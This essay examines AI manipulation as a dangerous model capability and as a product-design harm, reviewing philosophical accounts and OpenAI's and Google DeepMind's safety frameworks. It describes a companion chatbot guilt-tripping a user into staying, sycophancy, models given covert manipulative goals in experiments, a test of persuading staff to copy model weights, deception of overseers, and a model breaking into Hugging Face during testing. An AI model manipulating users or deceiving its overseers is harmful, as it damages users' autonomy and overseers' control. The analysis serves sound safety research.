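# AI manipulation as a dangerous model capability and as a harm of product design

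## What manipulation is, and two ways to locate the harm

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system, usually a chatbot, that changes what people believe or do by bypassing their reasoning. Companies that train large language models have mostly treated it as an ability a model may acquire, like hacking, which they should test for before release. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use software, have treated it as something companies do to their users through product design. People who hold these two views can disagree about what went wrong in the same event.

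In a hypothetical case, a woman has spent an hour talking to a companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or confidant. When she types that she is going to bed, the app replies, "Oh. Already? I was about to tell you something. I'll just sit here on my own, then." She feels guilty and stays for another twenty minutes.

A professional model tester would read this as evidence about the model. Just as the user was about to leave, the model produced a line that made her feel guilty and changed what she did. The tester would want to know how often such lines work, on whom, and whether the same ability could influence how someone votes or manages their pension. Under this capability framing, the danger lies in what a model can do to people's beliefs and behaviour.

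A product researcher would ask why the line was there at all. Perhaps the company wanted longer sessions, and trained, instructed or tested the app until it produced lines like this one. The line takes no special talent; any sulking teenager could write it. But the app can deliver it every night to everyone who tries to leave, and the company could switch it off tomorrow. This is the design framing: the harm lies in what a company chose to build, train for or switch on. (The case is not far-fetched, since researchers have counted farewells of this kind in real companion apps.)

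### The words for influence

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to start taking a drug. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does, whether its methods are fair or unfair. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject, such as the drug's trial results. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, as when the doctor dwells on how the patient's children will cry at the funeral. Deception means causing a false belief. The doctor would be deceiving the patient by saying that the drug has no side effects, knowing that it does. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, as when the patient may not leave the ward until she swallows the pill. A nudge changes how someone's options are arranged without taking any away. For example, a clinic form might have the box for the drug already ticked.

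This vocabulary is close to that of El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They count deception as a special case of manipulation and leave coercion outside persuasion, because a person can at least in theory resist persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving reasons that people can inspect, which excludes manipulation. A headline about persuasive AI may therefore include manipulation or exclude it. Real conversations also mix such reasons with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

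The long-running debate over whether nudges manipulate also applies to chatbots. Defenders of nudging point out that some layout is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. A chatbot also has to answer a goodbye somehow, and any answer may affect whether the user stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) argues that the inevitability of some influence does not justify choosing an exploitative kind. It gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

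### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation (guilt trips, gaslighting, emotional blackmail) and on very little about what the examples have in common.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. They worry more about the damage to the target's autonomy than about any money the target loses. Their definition would distinguish manipulation from argument and threats, which both work in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He borrows a case in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she cancels the trip. The father need not hide anything, yet the guilt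 trip still looks like manipulation. A defender of the hidden-influence definition can reply that Janice knows what her father is doing and has made her own decision for a bad reason. Klenk also objects that, under this definition, manipulation stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. He says the natural policy would then be to train victims to notice, when the manipulators are the ones who should be restrained.

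The woman with the companion app can see what the sulky line is for, but not whether the company tested six farewells and chose the one that kept people on the app longest. Whether the line counts as manipulation therefore depends on which part of the influence has to be hidden. Klenk (2024) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that the hidden-influence account must specify this before anyone can apply it to generative AI.

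Other writers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, but "bypass" can easily be defined too narrowly or too broadly. If it means that the target does not deliberate at all, then only hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined qualify. Guilt trips do not, because their targets do deliberate. If it means any influence that is not rational, then it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, holds that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning rather than bypass it, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. Describing manipulation as influence that bypasses *or weakens* reasoning covers both ideas, though it leaves open which appeals to feeling weaken reasoning.

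Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, focuses on the mental state the manipulator tries to produce in the target. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, such as that a belief should be true and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states fall short of those ideals, as Iago does when he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The account also fits the goodbye case rather well, because guilt at abandoning a piece of software is out of place if the software cannot be lonely. It fits nagging and peer pressure less well, since a teenager who nags for a phone need not trick anybody. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover them, arguing that pressure also induces a mistake, namely acting against one's own better judgement. Whether all pressure works this way is still disputed.

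Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows them any reasons they may have to do so. He need not want to mislead them. It is enough that he would have used the method even if it showed them no such reasons. Klenk applies this test to the meditation app Headspace, asking whether its designers would have chosen their push messages if these had not shown users a reason to be mindful. If the designers only wanted engagement, the messages are manipulative, even when meditation does the user good. Under this definition, a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulation. Klenk accepts this, adding that manipulation is not always wrong.

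A fifth option is to use several criteria and count bypassed reason, trickery and pressure all as manipulation, as some AI safety researchers have done. Klenk objects that these forms of influence need different remedies. For example, a disclaimer may cure hidden influence but do nothing about pressure.

### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Two of these accounts require intention. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional as well as covert, and Noggle's 1996 definition treats manipulation as an attempt. The basic version of the bypassing-reason account doesn't require intention, because it describes what happens to the target, though several philosophers, including Renzo, add intention to their versions. The carelessness account is in between, because it requires the influencer to have an aim but not a plan to lead anyone astray.

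Language models make the intention requirement doubtful. Most people think AI systems lack intentions, and if a model has something like them, they are opaque. The people around it may not have intended anything bad either. Klenk takes an example from the designer Harry Brignull's work on deceptive interfaces. Many websites run A/B tests, which show different visitors different versions of a page, and some tools automatically install whichever version sells more. That version may contain a dark pattern, a design that serves the provider by steering users into choices they would not otherwise make. The site's owner wanted sales and never checked the design. If manipulation requires an intention to trick, nobody has manipulated the site's users.

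Philosophers have several answers to whether software can manipulate people if it has no intentions. One can drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and conclude that software never manipulates; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy predicts that many readers will find both answers unappealing. One can say that machines manipulate in a looser sense. Klenk suggests interpreting his own account in terms of function, so that a "watch next video" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and not to reveal reasons to them. Or one can call a system manipulative because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from manipulating. This last answer seems the most useful for products because it replaces a question about a machine's mind with one about a company's diligence, which can be settled using documents and testimony.

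Outside philosophy, people have simply chosen one of the two views. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of leading models, treats manipulation as a property of outputs and makes no claim about what models intend. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, defines it by an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and a perceived deniability. The sulky goodbye could count as manipulation under the first approach but not under the second, if nobody intended it.

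Outputs alone, however, may not show whether manipulation is taking place. Klenk points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. To tell which, one may need to know why the speaker or system produced it.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the way the influence works, which damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking, whatever they go on to do. Outcome harm comes from the result. On their scheme, manipulation always involves some process harm and may or may not lead to a bad outcome. If the goodbye was manipulative, then, it harmed the woman even if she shrugged and went to bed. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still end badly. For example, a chatbot might give someone sound reasons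 to eat better and so set off an eating disorder.

They argue for more attention to process, since companies' policies had focused on outcomes such as self-harm. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. For example, advice to count calories can help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. People agree more widely that manipulation is objectionable in itself, and stopping it should also prevent some bad outcomes.

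That agreement is wide but not complete. Philosophers usually hold that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much of the wrong, because the target of manipulation still makes a choice. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, "process harm" needs a further argument each time, and a regulator who relied on it alone would have a weaker case than El-Sayed and colleagues suppose.

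*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) later turned this distinction into two measures. Its proxy for process harm is propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics under given instructions. Its proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, how often an attempt to influence people changes their beliefs or behaviour. Both are imperfect. Efficacy includes people who changed their minds for good reasons, and the researchers could not ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers to see whether it occurred. The paper also defines manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing reason, but the researchers count cues in a transcript, which do not establish intent. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants, more frequent manipulation did not consistently go with more success, so a low score on one measure does not guarantee a low score on the other.

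### From a model to a product

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks. Under these rules, a model that reaches a set level of capability, called a capability threshold, must have extra safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI removed persuasion from that framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its own five months later. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the Google DeepMind threshold exploratory and describes it in terms of misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate other people. One sulky goodbye from a chatbot is far less severe than the harms OpenAI describes, though Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that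 small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

Post-training follows a model's initial large-scale training on text and shapes how the model behaves towards users. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model produce more of the kind they like. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that this can promote sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A model can learn to flatter without anyone asking it to, if raters enjoy flattery.

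A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model and that users usually do not see. It might give a companion character a name, a past and a dread of being left alone. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to create their experimental conditions. In one, they told the model to pursue a covert goal with specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave the same model the covert goal without prescribing tactics, and told it not to deceive. King reports that manipulation was most frequent when the model had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

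The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds it into a product and offers it to people. One company may do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but a small firm can also rent a model from a large developer, write the system prompt, and decide when the app sends notifications. The developer can then test the model before release without knowing about the lonely character, and the deployer who knows about the character did not choose the post-training.

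The work therefore falls to different people at different times under the two framings. Both cover a model's propensity to manipulate, which safety testers measure, but it depends on the training and instructions a company chose.

| | Capability framing | Design framing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the blame falls | What the model is able to do to people | What a company chose to build, train for or switch on |
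| Who must act | The developer | Whoever made the choice: the deployer, the developer, or both |
| When | Before release, and when a model reaches a threshold | During design, and for as long as the product is on offer |
| What to measure | Efficacy and propensity in controlled tests | Features, defaults and instructions, and their effects on users |
| What counts as a remedy | Extra safeguards, or a delayed or restricted release | A changed or removed feature, or a different training goal |

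## OpenAI's persuasion category and its removal in 2025

In December 2023 OpenAI published a safety framework that listed persuasion as one of four possible sources of catastrophe, along with hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently predicted on Twitter that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it became superhuman in general, The Decoder reported in *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. The category's history illustrates how a capability threshold works and why persuasion fits one awkwardly.

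### From threat model to release decision

A threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to harm, and OpenAI's threat model for persuasion was mostly about cost. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined persuasive capability as the level of human persuasive content that a model can "commoditize", or produce for almost nothing. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a polished podcast, normally takes a lot of human work. A model would make everything up to its own level of skill nearly free, so it would not have to beat the best human persuaders to matter. With a model as good as an ordinary canvasser, a campaign that can pay for ten thousand doorstep conversations could have one with every voter in the country.

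OpenAI's persuasion category covered deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or secrets), but also accurate, well-argued op-eds. OpenAI was in effect measuring how persuasive a model was, and a model could score highly without manipulating anybody.

Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A released chatbot may refuse to write propaganda, so testing it would measure its refusals more than its skill. OpenAI therefore planned to test versions without safety measures, tailor the prompts to the task, and train some versions further for the particular misuse. It also planned to repeat the tests throughout training, including whenever a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods) had more than doubled. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,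 an online commentary on the 2025 revision, OpenAI ignored its plan for extra training. If so, its results may have understated what a determined propagandist could get a model to do.

OpenAI's 2023 document contained a sample scorecard with placeholders for the results. One proposed test would compare how far model-written and human-written articles shifted readers' political beliefs. Another would have people hold a long-running conversation with a digital "friend" and measure whether a model changed more minds than a human in that role. Other tests would look at whether people took an action, such as donating to a charity, installing a browser extension or typing their password into a fake login page. One would test whether the model could persuade OpenAI's own employees to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a new location. The "friend" test is the closest to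 the companion app in the earlier example, but it would have measured changes in the user's political beliefs, not whether the app kept her from going to bed.

What OpenAI actually ran was narrower. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, covered persuasion for GPT-4o and o1 in 2024 and for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. For GPT-4o, the company measured whether AI-written articles and AI conversations moved people's political opinions. Three other tests appeared in the later cards:

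- **ChangeMyView** takes its name from a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The model writes replies, and graders compare them with human ones.
- **MakeMePay** has the model play a con artist who tries to get money out of another model.
- **MakeMeSay** has the model try to steer another model into saying a codeword without noticing that this is the aim.

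OpenAI rated all three models Medium for persuasion. The MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence about people because their targets are language models. They do test trickery, though, which a contest between political articles may not.

The ratings refer to a scale of four levels, which OpenAI described as speculative.

| Level | What the model's persuasion is comparable to | What OpenAI expected to follow |
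|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as a reputable newspaper's op-ed or a talk with a random person | Real help for biased journalism, election campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Something able to make almost anyone act against their own interests | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

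The gap between Medium and High was very large. Medium meant a model was about as persuasive as an ordinary person, while High suggested the leader of a national movement. A model could therefore become far more persuasive than most people and still be rated Medium. OpenAI also never defined the "change agent" in its description of High, or described an experiment that would detect one.

OpenAI would rate every model before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or below.

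In the document's first worked example, OpenAI's Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model has reached High for persuasion and reports this to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of people from across the company. The group's chair accepts the evidence. The company must then hold back the model until safeguards bring it down to Medium, and must protect it against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups. The advisory group agrees on a set of safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves them, and the board does not use its power to overrule the decision. The model goes on sale after further tests and an outside audit.

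In its sample scorecard, OpenAI imagined safeguards that reduced a model's persuasiveness from that of typical human content to that of a low-quality article, but it did not specify what they would be. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests about biological weapons and lose few customers. But persuasion is hard to separate from ordinary good writing, and people pay for these models partly because they write better than a low-quality article. A developer could, for example, refuse political requests or limit access to trusted customers, but it could hardly make the model unconvincing on every subject.

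### The five criteria

OpenAI published its second version on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical, and three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these before release and prepares safeguards in advance. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

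- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could plausibly reach OpenAI's bar for severe harm, with casualties in the thousands or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
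- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

A second list, the "Research Categories", covers capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI's one-paragraph explanation says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they fail. The same sentence mentions the definition of severe harm, which suggests that the criterion is severity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), concluded that the only technical ground he could find for the exclusion was the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion.

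Testing persuasion against each criterion gives a more mixed picture. What follows is a reconstruction and not OpenAI's own reasoning.

Persuasion probably meets the **plausible** criterion, which only requires an identifiable causal path. OpenAI described one in 2023, in which a very persuasive model swings elections or extracts state secrets. That path ends at a political outcome, and extending it to deaths or financial losses, perhaps through a war or a financial panic, is speculative.

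Measurability looks like the most serious obstacle to tracking persuasion. Researchers can measure whether a conversation shifts someone's opinion, but that is far from showing whether a model could change a country's politics. Testing the Critical level directly would mean trying to make volunteers act against their own interests, which no ethics board is likely to allow. However, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which is also hard to measure. The High threshold there is an impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

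Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and manipulates them into spending an average of $20 each on things they would not otherwise have bought. The total loss is 500 million × $20 = $10 billion. If the "hundreds of billions" of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at $200 billion, this is one-twentieth of the threshold, and users would have to lose an average of $400 each to reach it. A company could therefore do small harms to a great many people without its model posing a severe risk in OpenAI's sense.

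The result is different for physical harm. If one in 100,000 of the same users were gravely injured, that would be 5,000 people, which meets OpenAI's threshold of "thousands". OpenAI also sets no time limit, so a loss of $20 per user per year would reach $200 billion after twenty years. Whether persuasion is severe enough therefore depends partly on whether small or scattered harms may be added together. OpenAI doesn't address this, though the dangers it describes in its tracked categories are mostly attacks or sudden losses of control.

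Severity also does not easily explain why OpenAI changed its mind. In 2023, OpenAI included persuasion under a definition of catastrophic risk that already referred to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals". Either persuasion never met that definition, or OpenAI revised its view of what persuasive models could do.

Persuasion should count as a "net new" risk under OpenAI's own wording, even though propaganda and confidence tricks are very old. That wording allows a risk to count as new if AI changes the scale or cost of the outcome, or who can bring it about. Low cost was central to the 2023 threat model, and the Critical level described a superhuman power to persuade, which no tool available in 2021 could supply.

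**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Persuasion usually works slowly, and people can often undo its effects. Voters can remove a government, and a customer can cancel a subscription. Some results are permanent, such as a suicide or a war, but a critic of the category could fairly reply that most persuasion doesn't lead to such results.

Whether persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria depends heavily on the level of persuasion. Medium persuasion, which OpenAI's models had reached, probably fails on severity and remediability. Critical persuasion, if it is possible at all, would meet every criterion except perhaps measurability, because a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be dangerous by any standard. OpenAI ruled on the category as a whole, but the upper levels are surely what matter for a framework intended to prepare for future models.

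### Where persuasion went

OpenAI moved persuasion to three other parts of its safety work, which it listed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change.

The first was the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to the 2025 framework, the Spec prohibits using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also relied on usage rules that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on misuse investigations in which staff look for influence operations and shut them down. It added that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops ways to record where media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

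These measures mostly address people who use a model to influence the public. They would do little for the woman with the companion app. She already knows she is talking to an AI, so labeling the text as AI-generated gives her no new information. No one is canvassing her, and there is no malicious customer whose account OpenAI could close. If the product itself is manipulating her, an investigation into misuse by customers would not find the cause.

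Parts of the old category stayed in the framework under other names. In 2023 OpenAI had put deception and social engineering under persuasion. In the 2025 version, social engineering appears within the Research Category for long-range autonomy, as something a model might need to do to complete a cyberattack. Deception appears under "Undermining Safeguards", which concerns the risk that a model will deceive the people overseeing it. OpenAI thus kept an interest in models that fool people as a step towards some other catastrophe, but stopped treating the influence itself as the danger.

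The 2025 framework also mentions continuing research on models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. Later that April, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. None of the persuasion tests proposed in 2023 would have measured this fault. OpenAI has since developed tests for emotional reliance, meaning a user's unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026 with what was then its most capable released model, and the card includes these tests in a set of evaluations for users under 18.

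For these users, OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. With users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships. OpenAI also built protections into the product, such as parental controls and suggestions that teenagers take a break after long sessions. GPT-6 Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of emotional reliance. The test uses deliberately difficult examples drawn from real conversations, so the scores do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

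Emotional-reliance tests are very different from capability tests. When OpenAI tests for bioweapons, it uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that it can learn the worst the model could do. It ran the tests for under-18s with the protections switched on to learn what a teenager would encounter. This approach is close to treating manipulation as a harm of product design, even though the results appear in a system card alongside tests for dangerous capabilities.

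### Criticism of the removal

Mowshowitz had considered the persuasion category one of the best parts of the 2023 framework, since other companies' frameworks lacked it. He accepted that society has to deal with many of the milder problems. But he argued that society could not cope with a model at the Critical level, and that a company should start tracking a danger long before it arrives. He would have kept persuasion at least as a Research Category.

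Mowshowitz sees some sense in leaving out harms that people can deal with after they start, but he thinks persuasion could be an exception, because those affected might be persuaded not to stop it. A sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users, and possibly other AI systems, that it was not very persuasive. He believes this problem begins well below the Critical level.

The argument holds only if a model can persuade nearly everyone who might intervene, and journalists, courts and rival companies can investigate a chatbot without talking to it at length. It is easier to accept a weaker version, that manipulation takes longer to discover than a cyberattack because people who have been manipulated often don't know it and so don't complain. That delay should worry a company that plans to rely on catching problems after release.

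Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for *Fortune* the day after the announcement. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, described the change more than he criticized it. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it under its existing rules for model development and use. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, because AI's persuasive abilities there were still in dispute.

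Others were harsher. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to particular people, such as children or those living in authoritarian states. Her objection is really to the severity criterion, because a scale that starts at thousands of casualties excludes harm to one person, however bad it is. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approach it.

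### The case for OpenAI's choice

Some people who care about AI safety agreed with OpenAI's decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* harshly criticizes much of the new framework and OpenAI's record of keeping promises, but approves of dropping persuasion. Its author remained somewhat worried about models' ability to manipulate and deceive, but less so about their ability to change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, found it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. The researcher thought the risk was hard to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a chemical attack.

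Persuasion is "ambivalent" because it also has many good uses, whereas hardly anyone needs a model to help them make nerve gas. *Fortune* mentioned research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A rule that limited persuasiveness itself would also limit this use.

The old category also had very little effect. Mowshowitz, who wanted to keep it, conceded that any decent model would by then be rated at least Medium, and OpenAI could release Medium models. The threshold for the next level was so high and vague that it is hard to say what evidence would have met it. OpenAI was therefore running tests that seemed unlikely to change a decision, which is one argument for a shorter list of dangers that a company takes seriously.

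Finally, the danger of an influence operation depends largely on factors outside the model, such as how many fake accounts the operators have, whether anyone reads them, and whether the target audience already half believes the message. Investigators can see some of this after a model is released, but testers can see almost none of it before then.

These are good reasons for removing a threshold that did not work, but weaker reasons for leaving persuasion off the research list, where OpenAI placed other capabilities that it could not yet measure rigorously. Listing persuasion would have committed the company to developing threat models and better tests, publishing summaries where feasible, and sending periodic reviews to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI said that it was continuing to study persuasion anyway, so this would have added little work. Because persuasion is not on the list, nobody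 is responsible under the framework for noticing when it has become serious enough to track.

### A partial return in 2026

OpenAI did not follow when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Persuasion returned to OpenAI's formal risk documents only in May 2026, for legal reasons. It appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. One of the four "systemic" risks it covers is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior," with examples such as influence operations and election interference.

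This document sets a much lower threshold for harm. Its systemic risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The $10 billion loss in the earlier example is ten times that amount, but it would be hard to describe 500 million separate purchases as one incident.

In practice, OpenAI still gives manipulation lighter treatment than the other three risks. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. For manipulation, it gives no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing a model beforehand. This position is much the same as in April 2025, but OpenAI now objects to pre-release evaluation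 as a method rather than arguing that the harm is too small to qualify.

OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document and described it as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Harmful manipulation therefore counted as a systemic risk in the document OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators, while the Preparedness Framework's list of tracked risks still left out persuasion.

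That list may change again. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI then found that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. The report was based on OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which promises a broader approach built on monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion.

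## Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold and the other developers' choices

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which also covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The framework dates from May 2024, when Google DeepMind became the third developer to adopt one, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, kept the manipulation level word for word.

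### The wording of the level

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each describes the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody added safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably follow.

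Google doesn't define "systematically" or "substantially". The most natural reading is that "systematically" refers to how reliably the model succeeds and "substantially" to how much it influences each person. A chatbot that shifted everyone's view of a tax by one point on a hundred-point scale would have a systematic effect, but not a substantial one. If it instead persuaded a single user to empty their pension, the effect would be substantial but not systematic. To meet the threshold, the model must change behaviour as well as beliefs.

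The change must happen in "identified high stakes contexts". Google decides which contexts count, and the framework doesn't list them. When Google applied the level to its Gemini 3 Pro model, it focused on the high-risk domains that its experts judged "least remote". Some selection is unavoidable because nobody can test persuasion on every subject. But a model could be dangerous in a context that nobody picked because it didn't sound high-stakes, such as a bedtime chat with a companion app.

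The influence must also occur "over the course of interactions with the model", so the person being manipulated has to be talking to it. Google DeepMind (2026) later described the level as covering "direct human-AI interactions". A troll farm that used a model to write fake posts would seem to fall outside it, whereas OpenAI's 2023 category included written propaganda. In this respect, Google's level is closer to the case of the companion app than OpenAI's category was. The wording could also cover influence that builds up over weeks.

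Finally, the result must be "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote defines "additional" as compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is normally the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500 billion loss would count as $5 billion. OpenAI's definition allows one to calculate how far a loss of $20 for each of 500 million users falls short, but Google's doesn't, because it puts no figure on "severe".

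Google marks the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change the level substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. The rules on release still apply to manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also included exploratory levels for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, but it attached no release criteria to those levels.

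### The assumed wrongdoer

Google classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, whether Google has deployed the model or someone has stolen it. The wrongdoer under this definition is someone like a fraudster or a hostile government. The safeguards Google lists are suited to stopping such actors and include monitoring, user verification, action against abusive accounts, and detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's rules.

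Suppose the maker of the companion app rents its model from Google and writes the system prompt that makes the character sulk. Google DeepMind doesn't define "threat actor", so it could perhaps treat the maker as one, but a search for jailbreaks and suspicious accounts is unlikely to flag a paying customer with an openly advertised product. If Google ran the app itself, the misuse rules would help even less. Google considers misuse by insiders and concludes that background checks and limits on access are enough for now, but neither would stop a product team doing what its managers asked.

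Google's misalignment thresholds concern whether a model can evade oversight or speed up AI research. None of them measures influence over users, although a model that manipulated users on its own initiative would naturally fall under misalignment. Google says it has other safety practices for risks outside the framework, so someone at the company may still be responsible for such cases.

In April 2026 Google added a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Such a level could have covered manipulation that does moderate damage to many people, but Google set them only for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment. It left open whether it would add others.

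### What happens when a model gets close

Google assesses each new frontier model before releasing it externally, and assesses later versions if they are materially more capable. It sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, to catch a model that might reach that level before the next assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if the model is far from the critical level, Google may adjust the alert threshold instead.

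A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, which is an argument, in a form others can assess, that the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) places the review of these cases before any external launch. A governance body inside Google has to accept the argument, which can rest on how well the safeguards withstand attack, how widely Google will offer the model, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before.

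Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company already offers an equally manipulative one with weaker safeguards. This reasoning is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer used it, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest. Google acknowledges that many of its safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

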